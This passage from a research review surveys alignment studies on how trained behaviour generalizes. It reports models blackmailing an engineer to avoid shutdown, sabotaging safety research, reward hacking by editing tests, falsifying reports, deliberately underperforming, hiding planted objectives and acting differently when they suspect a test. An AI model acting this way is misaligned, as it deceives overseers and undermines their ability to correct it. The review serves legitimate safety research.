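Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the good behaviour lasts when somebody tries to undo it. In one test, they added an instruction to play a bad medical adviser. The baseline's average score on five health evaluations fell by 0.251, and the trait model's by 0.119. An instruction to play a careful medical adviser raised both scores by about 0.09, so the trait model still responded to instructions. This comparison uses the matched baseline, so the trait training is a plausible cause of the trait model's smaller drop.

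In another test, the researchers fine-tuned the trait model and a comparison model to give bad medical advice, then checked how much their behaviour worsened elsewhere. On the general misalignment evaluation, the comparison model's score fell by 0.36 and the trait model's by only 0.08. The comparison model had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so the trait model's smaller drop could come from the reward for good character or from reinforcement learning itself. The researchers acknowledge that a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might also make a model's existing behaviour harder to change. Fine-tuning the matched baseline on the same bad advice would separate the two explanations.

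### Training on the test

Developers who find a model misbehaving on a test could also train it on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried this with Claude. The test gave the model a fictional task with a strong goal and a tempting, unethical way to achieve it. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it could use the affair to blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over the three types of scenario.

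The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. These contained about 30 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Fine-tuning on them only reduced the misbehaviour rate to 15%, although every transcript showed the right action in a situation very similar to the test.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing the transcripts with the preference model, the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked "even worse". They think the preference model of the time was poor at judging what behaviour is appropriate in such scenarios. A reward model can thus be good enough to train a chat assistant but still judge poorly how an agent should act when it may be replaced. Held-out comparisons from ordinary chats might not reveal this problem.

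Changing the explanations that came with the right action did help. The researchers generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, for instance to act transparently and respect established rules, and removed the instruction before training. In these transcripts, the assistant discussed its ethical reasons instead of merely ignoring the temptation. With the best instruction, the rate of misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with roughly 85 million tokens of such data it fell to about 1%.

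A much smaller dataset did equally well. It contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The assistant faced no temptation itself in these conversations, whereas the test's scenarios required it to act rather than advise. The advice data also gave the best overall result on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, which neither dataset imitated. Training on scenarios like the test had not reduced misalignment on this held-out assessment.

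The subject of the advice data wasn't enough to produce this effect. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to where it started. The researchers also chose this dataset after comparing many on the temptation scenarios, so its score on those scenarios may be slightly inflated, which makes the held-out assessment better evidence.

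#### Why a trained-on test is weak evidence

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that training gave a model a generally better disposition or only taught it how to behave on tasks like the training data. A model with the better disposition passes the blackmail test 95% of the time. If the training data contained nothing like the test, a model that learned only the narrow lesson might pass 20% of the time, so a pass raises the probability of the better disposition from 50% to 83%. If the training data was full of blackmail scenarios, a model with the narrow lesson might also pass 90% of the time. The same pass then raises the probability only to 51%, so it provides almost no evidence about the disposition.

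The developer also loses an alarm. A failed blackmail test can be a symptom of a wider problem, and training on the test removes the symptom whether or not the problem remains. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky for this reason. They report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which trained on scenarios like these, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far from its training data much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not. (The two models differ in other ways too, so this is only suggestive.)

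Training on a known failure can still make sense. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible when the only aim is to stop one particular trick for getting past a model's safeguards. But the developer then needs a different test to learn about the model's behavior beyond that trick.

### The same demonstrations, different values

Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the reasons a model associates with good behaviour affect how far the behaviour spreads. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly using midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining (in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text) and the fine-tuning that turns it into an assistant.

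The researchers wrote two specifications that recommend the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One bases them on affordability and the other on American culture. The researchers trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, each on generated documents about one of the specifications. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats, which expressed the cheese preferences. When asked about art, transport and fashion, the copy trained on the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items. The copy trained on the American-culture documents took more pro-American positions on political questions.

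This is the clearest example in a language model of training data that fits two goals. Anyone who inspected only the fine-tuning data, or tested the models only on cheese, would consider the two models equivalent. The experiment doesn't show which value a model would learn from ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately instilled both values.

Li and colleagues then used the method to make models safer. They wrote a specification that discusses self-preservation and explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They midtrained two models on documents about the specification, fine-tuned them on simple conversations, and tested them as an email agent that learns it may be replaced and can do harm to prevent it. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning, without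 the midtraining, left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively. With much more fine-tuning data, Qwen3-32B's rate came close to zero with or without midtraining, so the test could no longer measure the documents' effect.

They also compared kinds of specification. Some models trained on bare rules reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases, compared with 12% when the specification had more detailed rules and 2% when it explained the reasons behind the rules. So a model can learn the wording of a rule and use it for another purpose, and testing whether it knows its rules would not reveal this.

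### An effect that faded with distance

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the aligned action in a fictional scenario, and another on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the misaligned action. The third skipped this stage. All three then went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

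The researchers tested the three models at increasing distances from the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional scenarios, the models came out in the expected order, with the aligned documents best and the misaligned ones worst. The gap was smaller on questions that came from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly further from the documents.
- On tests in a chat format, both sets of documents led to scores at or above those of the model without any. The aligned documents were clearly better on a blackmail test, and the *misaligned* ones were better on a test of concern for human well-being.
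- On tests in which the model acts as an agent, the three models' average scores were not significantly different.

The version with misaligned documents serves as a control, as the generic-helpfulness run did for Jagadeesh and colleagues. Documents about misbehaving AIs improved the chat results about as much as the aligned documents did, so the aligned content can't be the reason for the improvement. If OpenAI had compared the aligned documents only with no documents, the chat results would have looked like a success. Perhaps either set made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, which then helped it during reinforcement learning.

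This is hard to reconcile with the results from Li and colleagues, or with those from Kutasov and colleagues, who reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The training that followed the documents may partly explain the difference. Li and colleagues next fine-tuned on conversations that put the specification into practice, and neither stage alone was nearly as effective as both together. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, but their environments rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI then trained its model on mathematics and code, where nothing rewarded the behaviour in the documents. This explanation is a guess, because the documents also differed in content.

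The timing of training could matter as well. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short reflections on right and wrong into about 10% of a model's pretraining documents. One model with 3 billion parameters was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections only at the end. After identical fine-tuning, the model with early reflections chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas unlike its training, but late reflections did not have this effect. The gap between the two models was 19 points, compared with about 4 points in a smaller pair. Late reflections did make the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards, so a test of jailbreaks alone would not have revealed the difference in values. The models are tiny by current standards, and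 the dilemmas measured which of two options a model assigned a higher probability, not what it would do as an agent.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Bad behaviour learned in a narrow part of training can also spread beyond it. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and first saw it in models that learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues showed that it can also start with reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward to score well without doing the task.

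In one experiment, language models were first trained on documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained with reinforcement learning in coding environments that allowed such cheating. The models learned to cheat, and at around the same point in training they also began to try to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people and reason about harmful goals. The coding reward did not require any of this, so a narrow flaw in the reward signal led the models to learn much broader misbehavior.

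The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues found was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still cheats, but the wider misbehaviour mostly doesn't appear. The same actions are rewarded with or without the added sentence, yet the models behave differently elsewhere, so the reward signal alone isn't enough to infer what goal a model learned.

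Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both findings on an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They made the tests for 103 coding problems incorrect, so that a model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. They measured misalignment by combining an automated auditor's ratings with results from two scenarios, one in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and another in which it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned on these measures, while those that never learned to cheat did not. Inoculation prompting kept the misalignment scores of cheating models close to those of models that never cheated. However, a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from such prompts on its models.

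Jose and Stastny then tested whether they could give the model the reassuring belief in advance. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on generated documents written like ordinary pretraining text. About 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The model appeared to accept this idea. It agreed with it when asked directly, applied it to related tasks, defended it in debate and judged its own cheating more favourably.

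The model had appeared to hold the belief in every test before reinforcement learning. But when it then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model without the documents. On a combined score where higher is worse, its runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt. The p-value was 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs.

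To check that documents can influence later learning at all, Jose and Stastny wrote another set that linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an action's outcomes determine whether it is right or wrong. Models that read these documents and then learned to cheat gave noticeably more consequentialist answers to ethical questions, while cheating without the documents had no such effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that pretraining presumably creates. They tested only one model and one environment, and a larger or better-written set of documents might override the existing association.

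### How far the tests were from training

Some of these out-of-distribution tests were further from training than others. For each study, the table lists the test least like the training and what the two still had in common.

| Study | What changed in training | A distant test | What the two still share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues, health-only run | Rewards in health conversations | Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Both call for admitting a limit |
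| Kutasov and colleagues | Advice on users' dilemmas | Automated assessment of misaligned behaviour | Ethical choices under pressure |
| Li and colleagues | Documents and chats about a specification | Email agent that may be replaced | Self-preservation is a main topic of both |
| OpenAI | Stories about aligned or misaligned AIs | Covert actions and cheating as an agent | The general theme of AI misbehaviour |
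| Jose and Stastny | Rewards for cheating on code | Blackmail and framing a colleague | Little beyond the idea of breaking rules |

Most of the tests differ greatly from training in subject or format but less in the behaviour they call for. For example, the email test in the study by Li and colleagues requires long documents and software tools that the training conversations never used, but it tries to bring out fear of termination, which the specification addresses. The result is good evidence that a lesson about self-preservation carries over from conversation to action, but weaker evidence about other behaviour, such as honesty.

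Jagadeesh and colleagues raise the same doubt about their own study. A test for deceptive reasoning and a test for cheating on code look different, but they may both depend on a tendency towards honesty that the training rewarded directly. In the main run, the traits also included accepting shutdown and not quietly breaking rules, and one of the subjects was AI alignment research. The researchers see this overlap as part of their hypothesis, since they expect good behaviour in many areas to have a few common sources. If they are right, the overlap explains the transfer, but it also means that the tests were closer to the training than their variety suggests.

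A model may also have seen a test in its pretraining text. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this by using models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Another approach is to build tests from real use, as Jagadeesh and colleagues did for 16 of their 53 evaluations. The trait model beat the baseline on 14 of those 16, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, compared with an implied 11.5 or so on the other 37. Real conversations may leave less room for improvement, or the model may behave better when it recognises a test.

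### One disposition or several

Broad transfer is strong evidence against the idea that a model learned a separate rule for each training topic, because a rule about medical advice would not apply to cheating on code. A general disposition is a simpler explanation for gains across so many different tasks, and the generic-helpfulness run makes it likely that the reward for good character produced that disposition.

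But several general dispositions would lead to the same results. The trait model might have become more honest, or it might have become more cautious, which fits the higher refusal rate. It might also have learned to do whatever a careful evaluator would approve of. The coding tests rule out a crude version of this last possibility, in which the model aims only to pass the programming tests in front of it, because such a model would cheat. But the model could still be seeking the approval of whoever reads the transcript, since that reader also disapproves of cheating. Adding a fifty-fourth evaluation that also favours good behaviour would not separate these possibilities. That would take a case where the model expects the grader to prefer the worse behaviour, as with the shop's assistant.

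There is also some doubt about whether the disposition is a single trait. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations. If one trait controlled all the scores, a model that did well on one evaluation would usually do well on the rest. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, which is weak but more than chance would produce. A single factor accounted for 28.2% of the variation in scores, compared with 15% to 21% when the scores were randomly shuffled, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

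A model can also have different dispositions in different contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On standard questions, such as how to make money quickly, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. The researchers then added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data. With this instruction, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

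They found the same pattern with recipes. A version of GPT-4o trained on recipes, a fifth of which put poison in fish dishes while the rest were harmless, never gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip rather than a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. Further training on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not fully remove the problem in models trained on insecure code. MacDiarmid and colleagues had similarly found that ordinary RLHF left a model misaligned only in some contexts.

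These results suggest that a test is not always more informative when it is further from training. The standard questions were far from insecure code, and the models passed them. The models behaved badly only when a question combined a distant subject with a small reminder of the training data. A similar test of the appliance shop's assistant would ask about subjects that the new comparisons never covered, with some questions in neutral wording and others in the style of the comparisons. If the assistant is honest only when questions are in that style, it has learned from the new signal when to sound honest, and unfamiliar questions in any single style could fail to reveal this.

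## Tests of whether a model is aiming at the reward itself

A model could behave well on unfamiliar tasks because it has learned to work out what a grader wants. Nearly every test of good behaviour has a grader that prefers good behaviour, so a model with this skill could pass tests of honesty, caution and fairness without valuing any of them.

A model is reward-seeking if it chooses actions because it expects them to score well. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this from earning a high score. An agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and hit targets for points instead of finishing the race, but they don't count it as reward-seeking because it had no concept of a grader. Cheating doesn't necessarily make a model reward-seeking either. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same study,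 gives the example of a coding model that always marks difficult tests as ones to skip. It may do this from habit, without considering what the grader rewards.

A habit like this should persist when the model's beliefs about the grader change, whereas a reward-seeker should change its behaviour. The study therefore alters those beliefs and measures how much the model's behaviour changes.

### Setting the grader against someone else

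An early version of the experiment, which instilled one belief at a time, failed. The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then fine-tuned it on documents about a fictional EU law that required list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote list comprehensions to please them. Similarly, a model aiming to please users might infer that they like whatever the grader likes. Following one party's preference therefore doesn't show that the model is trying to please that party.

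The final version sets two parties against each other:

1. The researchers choose a matter of style with no right answer, such as list comprehensions or explicit loops, single or double quotation marks, or two ways of handling errors.
2. A language model writes about 4,600 documents for each party, in the form of memos, articles, training manuals and so on. In one set, the grader prefers comprehensions. In the other, users prefer loops. The documents describe only these preferences and never show an AI model acting on them, because the trained model might simply imitate it.
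3. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on both sets together, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
4. Both copies do the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

Let $R$ be the share of answers with feature $f$ (here, comprehensions), $G$ the grader and $D$ the opposing party. The measure is

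$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose a model uses comprehensions 90% of the time when the grader prefers them and 30% of the time when users do, a gap of 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users' preferences instead might have the opposite rates and a gap of −60. A model that favours comprehensions regardless of what the grader or users prefer would use them 90% of the time in both cases, for a gap of zero.

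For most comparisons, the researchers first convert each rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, because a gap in percentages can look small when a rate is already close to 0% or 100%. They use four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU coding law. The law is a control, since a model has little reason to care about it.

### Models with a known target

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose targets they already knew. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement identified the right party for all three. The grader-pleasing version had a gap of 81 points when the documents set the grader against users.

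The user-pleasing version was the exception on the other three sets of tasks, where it leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers suspect the training was at fault, because the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role least well. That is plausible, but it means the validation did not fully succeed.

They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack by rewarding them for passing programming tests, which they learned to edit. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the original gpt-oss-120b showed a gap of 33 points in the grader's favour, averaged over the three opposing parties, and the reward-hacking version showed a gap of 86. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 2 points in the original and 15 in the reward-hacking version. The documents never mentioned editing tests,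 so a narrow habit of editing tests would not explain why these models also adopted the grader's preferred coding style.

### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, all without safety training. The researchers made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint to cover every combination of party pair, style choice and direction. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of these sets placed the coding in an ethical conflict, such as writing a compliance report that, if accurate, would ground an airline's fleet. In this part of the study, the researchers looked only at the style of the code, not at whether the model did the right thing.

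Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the earliest to the latest checkpoint against all three opposing parties, and the estimated probability of growth was essentially 1 in each case. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. But on the set with ethical dilemmas, the probability that the gap between grader and users had grown was only 0.17, so it more likely shrank.

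A preference about quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a promise-keeping task that tests honesty. Swapping the beliefs changed the late checkpoint's rate of broken promises by 78 points and the early one's by only 16. Under both beliefs, the early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before the fine-tuning, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty in general. The late checkpoint stayed near its original rate when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, which would make sense if it already expected completion to score well.

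The difference was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late checkpoint in a second test, where the model can avoid a penalty by falsifying a regulatory report. The late checkpoint's honesty on these tests therefore depended heavily on what it expected the grader to reward.

#### Other explanations for the trend

All four checkpoints recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked directly, which is evidence against the explanation that later checkpoints are just better at learning from documents. But the later ones mentioned the documents more often in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model had correctly recalled a preference. The average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 for each pairing with the grader. This evidence is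 weaker than that probability implies, because the filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten ethical tasks, and none on several of them.

The increase also appeared among answers of similar length, which suggests that longer reasoning does not fully explain it. It remained when the researchers used percentages instead of log-odds. They also scanned about 80,000 answers from all the models in the study for signs that a model suspected the documents were fake, and found one possible case. The scan could detect only doubts that a model wrote down.

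One largely untested explanation is that a model that has become a better programmer might respond more to what it knows about graders, because graders are closer to programming than leaders or laws are. The researchers suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as close to programming, but haven't done so. The trend also appeared on the ethical tasks, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

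They mention several other limits:

- The trend comes from one training run of one model family, on mostly short tasks.
- They had to adjust the documents and the fine-tuning extensively before the method worked. If a new model had no gap, it would be unclear whether it wasn't reward-seeking or the method had failed.
- The measurement compares only the parties in the documents. Something else, such as the written specification that OpenAI's models are supposed to follow, could influence the model more than the grader does.
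- Fine-tuning creates a new model. The researchers assume that it changes only the intended beliefs, and they did not check this on a broad range of unrelated prompts.

#### Why they did not use a prompt

Højmark and colleagues tried stating the two preferences in the prompt, which takes far fewer resources. Every checkpoint leaned towards the grader, but the late one did not consistently lean further than the early one. With the preferences in the user's message, the gap between grader and users rose from 56 to 69 points over training, while the gap between grader and leadership fell from 50 to 48. With the preferences in the other parts of the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. Five more prompt-based tests also gave conflicting results about which checkpoint was more reward-seeking.

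The researchers conclude that prompts can detect reward-seeking but can't rank checkpoints by how strongly they seek reward. Some of the models' reasoning supports this. One model treated the grader's stated preference as a trap and chose the leadership's preference instead. Another said it should side with users because graders would reward that. A prompt-based test would count both answers as evidence against reward-seeking.

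But part of the argument is circular. The researchers distrust the prompt-based ranking because it conflicts with their expectation that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking, and their main evidence for that expectation on these checkpoints comes from the document-based method. Deciding between the two methods requires independent evidence. The Redwood models provide some, since the document-based method gave larger gaps for models that somebody else had trained to chase rewards.

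### Models that reason about their graders

Another way to look for reward-seeking is to read the model's chain of thought. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies the same part of o3's training. It uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model was given. For example, a model with a programming task might reason about whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer.

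Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. During this training, statements that a situation looked like a test of alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations, although the training included no alignment tasks. Such statements stayed at zero on capability evaluations, but metagaming rose on both kinds of evaluation. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, because it also rose on the report-falsification test, where reasoning length hardly changed.

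Metagaming is not evidence of bad goals. On several tests, the rate of misaligned actions stayed about the same while metagaming increased. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also ran some of the tests for emergent misalignment and found none. A model can reason about its grader without acting on that reasoning, and a reward-seeker can act on its beliefs without writing them down. In the prompt-based tests by Højmark and colleagues, the early and late checkpoints both reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, although the document-based method showed a large difference between them.

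One critic of the term objects that "outside the scenario" has no clear meaning, since a model receives only text and any capable model will consider where the text came from. In one published transcript, the model answers a question about whether that same question is part of how developers oversee it, which it could hardly do without thinking about oversight. The critic argues that in such cases the researchers blame the model for not guessing which thoughts they consider appropriate.

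The researchers reply that they meant the example to illustrate how tangled the reasoning can become. They say it wasn't typical and that they weren't claiming the model had bad intentions. They agree that the concept needs a better definition, but point to clearer cases in which the model reasons about monitoring or scoring even though the task mentions neither. The objection is convincing for that transcript, and it is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution, but it doesn't explain why this kind of reasoning became so much more common while the tests stayed the same.

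The critic also thinks that the faults people see in everyday use look more like fixed habits than a flexible pursuit of reward. The experiments with contrasting beliefs are better evidence than any transcript, because a fixed habit would not reverse when the grader's preference does. But those experiments don't show how often released models behave this way. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.03% of assistant turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. They counted metagaming that appeared in written reasoning, so they could have missed cases.

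The training that turned the late checkpoint into the released o3 had mixed effects:

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falsifying a report | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Deliberately underperforming | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the apparent success in the first row meant that o3 had learned to act well for good reasons or had only stopped writing down its metagaming.

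### Anti-scheming training as a paired design

The same uncertainty affects studies that train a model specifically to behave better. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed the training signal and then tested whether the improvement depended on evaluation awareness.

Deliberative alignment teaches a model a written set of principles and trains it to reason about them before acting. Researchers used it to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming on a test, by training models on principles that prohibited deceiving people or acting covertly. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini.

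This is a large drop on held-out tests, but these models often wrote that they were probably being tested. To check whether this mattered, the researchers edited the written reasoning and let the model continue from there. Covert actions became less common when the edited reasoning treated the situation as a test, and more common when it did not. Believing it is being tested therefore directly affects the model's behaviour, and the researchers say they cannot rule out that this caused part of the drop.

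To see what it would take to measure that part, let $a$ be the share of runs in which the model believes it is being tested, and let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the rates of covert action with and without that belief. The overall rate is

$$p = a\,p_1 + (1-a)\,p_0$$

Training can reduce $p$ by lowering $p_1$ and $p_0$, which is what the developers want, or just by raising $a$. Suppose that before training $a$ is 10%, $p_1$ is 2% and $p_0$ is 14%, which makes the overall rate about 13%. If training only raised $a$ to 50%, the overall rate would fall to 8%, but the model would behave exactly as before in any situation it took to be real. With these numbers, raising $a$ alone could not bring the rate below 2%, so a fall to 0.4% would also require a lower $p_1$.

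Researchers can count a model's awareness of a test only when the model writes it down. If it often recognises a test without mentioning it, the measured $a$ is too low, and some of the apparent improvement in $p_0$ comes from runs in which the model knew it was being tested. Even a real reduction in $p_1$ could mean only that the model has learned what graders of such tests reward.

Some evidence supports this last concern. Højmark and colleagues report that the anti-scheming training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. They suggest that training a reward-seeker may only update its beliefs about what scores well.

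Running the experiment with contrasting beliefs before and after the anti-scheming training would help test this explanation. If the training changed what the model aims at, the model's behavior should depend less on what it believes the grader rewards. If covert actions fall but this dependence stays the same, the model has probably learned that graders penalize covert actions, and it might resume them if it came to believe otherwise.

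### Reward as a final goal or as a means

The behavioural selection model separates reward-seekers, which pursue reward for its own sake, from schemers, which score well to protect another goal. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. Their method does not separate the two, because both do what the grader scores highly when the score matters.

The difference matters most when graders lose their influence. A model that wants reward for its own sake might still look for something that resembles a score, or even try to take control of the process that produces the score. A model that uses reward as a means to another goal has no reason to keep pleasing graders who can no longer affect what it cares about.

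So a test that separates them has to vary the *consequences* of the score:

| Situation | Reward is the final goal | Reward is a means to stay deployed | Does what its developers intend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The grader rewards breaking a promise | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it |
| The model believes that nobody will use the score | Still tries to score well | Has no reason to chase the score | Does the task properly |
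| A high score would prevent deployment | Scores well | Underperforms | Answers as well as it can |

The test of deliberate underperformance is an example of the last row. The model learns that scoring above a threshold will block its deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared this with a version in which scoring *below* the threshold blocks deployment, so that a high score and deployment no longer conflict. During o3's capabilities training, reasoning about being tested increased significantly only in the original version. They think the released o3 underperforms at least partly because of how its score would affect its deployment or capabilities.

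This is some evidence that a model can care about more than its score. However, a model might also underperform because it thinks the hidden grader wants it to. A better test would keep the grader's preference fixed and change only what happens after grading. The method of contrasting beliefs could be adapted for this, with one set of documents saying that developers use the scores to retrain or replace models, and another saying that they throw the scores away. If the model pursued a high score only in the first case, that would suggest it treats reward as a means to something else, while pursuing one in both cases would be more consistent with reward as a final goal.

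Another possible test is to offer reward for behaviour that openly reveals misalignment. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks the late checkpoint for a random odd number, and a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model answers 4. If the model expected bad consequences from being caught, this answer would suggest that it wants reward for its own sake, because a schemer should avoid such an obvious giveaway. But the checkpoint had no safety training, so it may have had little reason to expect consequences, and a schemer might have given the same answer.

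## Audits for hidden objectives

Each test so far began with goals that researchers could name in advance, such as reaching a corner or pleasing a grader. In an alignment audit, the auditors investigate whether a model has undesired objectives without being told what those might be. The hardest to find are hidden objectives, which the model pursues but does not reveal in ordinary use or when asked.

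An audit that finds no hidden objective is reassuring only if similar audits usually detect hidden objectives when they exist. Researchers measure how often audits succeed by using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw.

### A model with a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the objective of doing whatever it thinks reward models rate highly. The training had three parts:

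1. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette. They then trained the model on generated documents that presented these errors as real findings.
2. They trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors. The documents alone had not made it do so.
3. In parallel, they trained it never to admit the reasons for its behaviour. Without this part, the model readily said that it wanted a high score.

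The five remaining errors tested what the model had learned. The 52 behaviours are connected only by the claim that reward models rate them highly, so a model that had learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to show the other five. The model did show them, and it also exploited new errors that the researchers introduced only at test time.

### The blind investigation

A "red" team trained the model and gave it to four "blue" teams, who knew nothing about its objective or training. Three of the blue teams could search a representative sample of the training data, and the fourth had no access to it.

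After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours. The team had to explain what caused it and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause. To answer correctly, teams had to attribute the behaviour to systematic errors in reward models and identify all 52.

The teams found plenty of odd behaviour just by chatting with the model, but its explanations were vague. For example, it said that chocolate added depth of flavour to sushi. When they asked it to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. When those words looked like private notes about what not to mention, the model sometimes continued them by mentioning reward models.

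The three teams with training data all succeeded, and the team without it failed. The decisive step was finding the small set of documents about reward-model errors. A team could then read the full list of errors in the data or ask the model for everything it knew about them.

On the fastest team, one researcher found these documents in 90 minutes using the prompt "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into interpretable features. Marks and colleagues later found the documents just as well by entering the same sentence into an ordinary semantic search of the training data, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the autoencoder can extract knowledge a model is hiding. The autoencoder was more useful when the starting point was a strange recipe, because a search returned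 only other recipes.

The game was therefore partly a search for a file, and Marks and colleagues warn that real training data may not contain a small subset that explains what is wrong with a model. They also advise against drawing strong conclusions from four teams. Only one team worked without the data, so its failure could have had other causes. Still, the result suggests that an outside auditor who can only talk to a model is in a much worse position than its developer.

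### The replication

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They used the same documents but replaced the second stage with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled several answers, counted how many of the errors each one exploited, and trained the model to prefer the answers with the highest counts. They trained on 46 of the 51 errors they list and held out the other 5.

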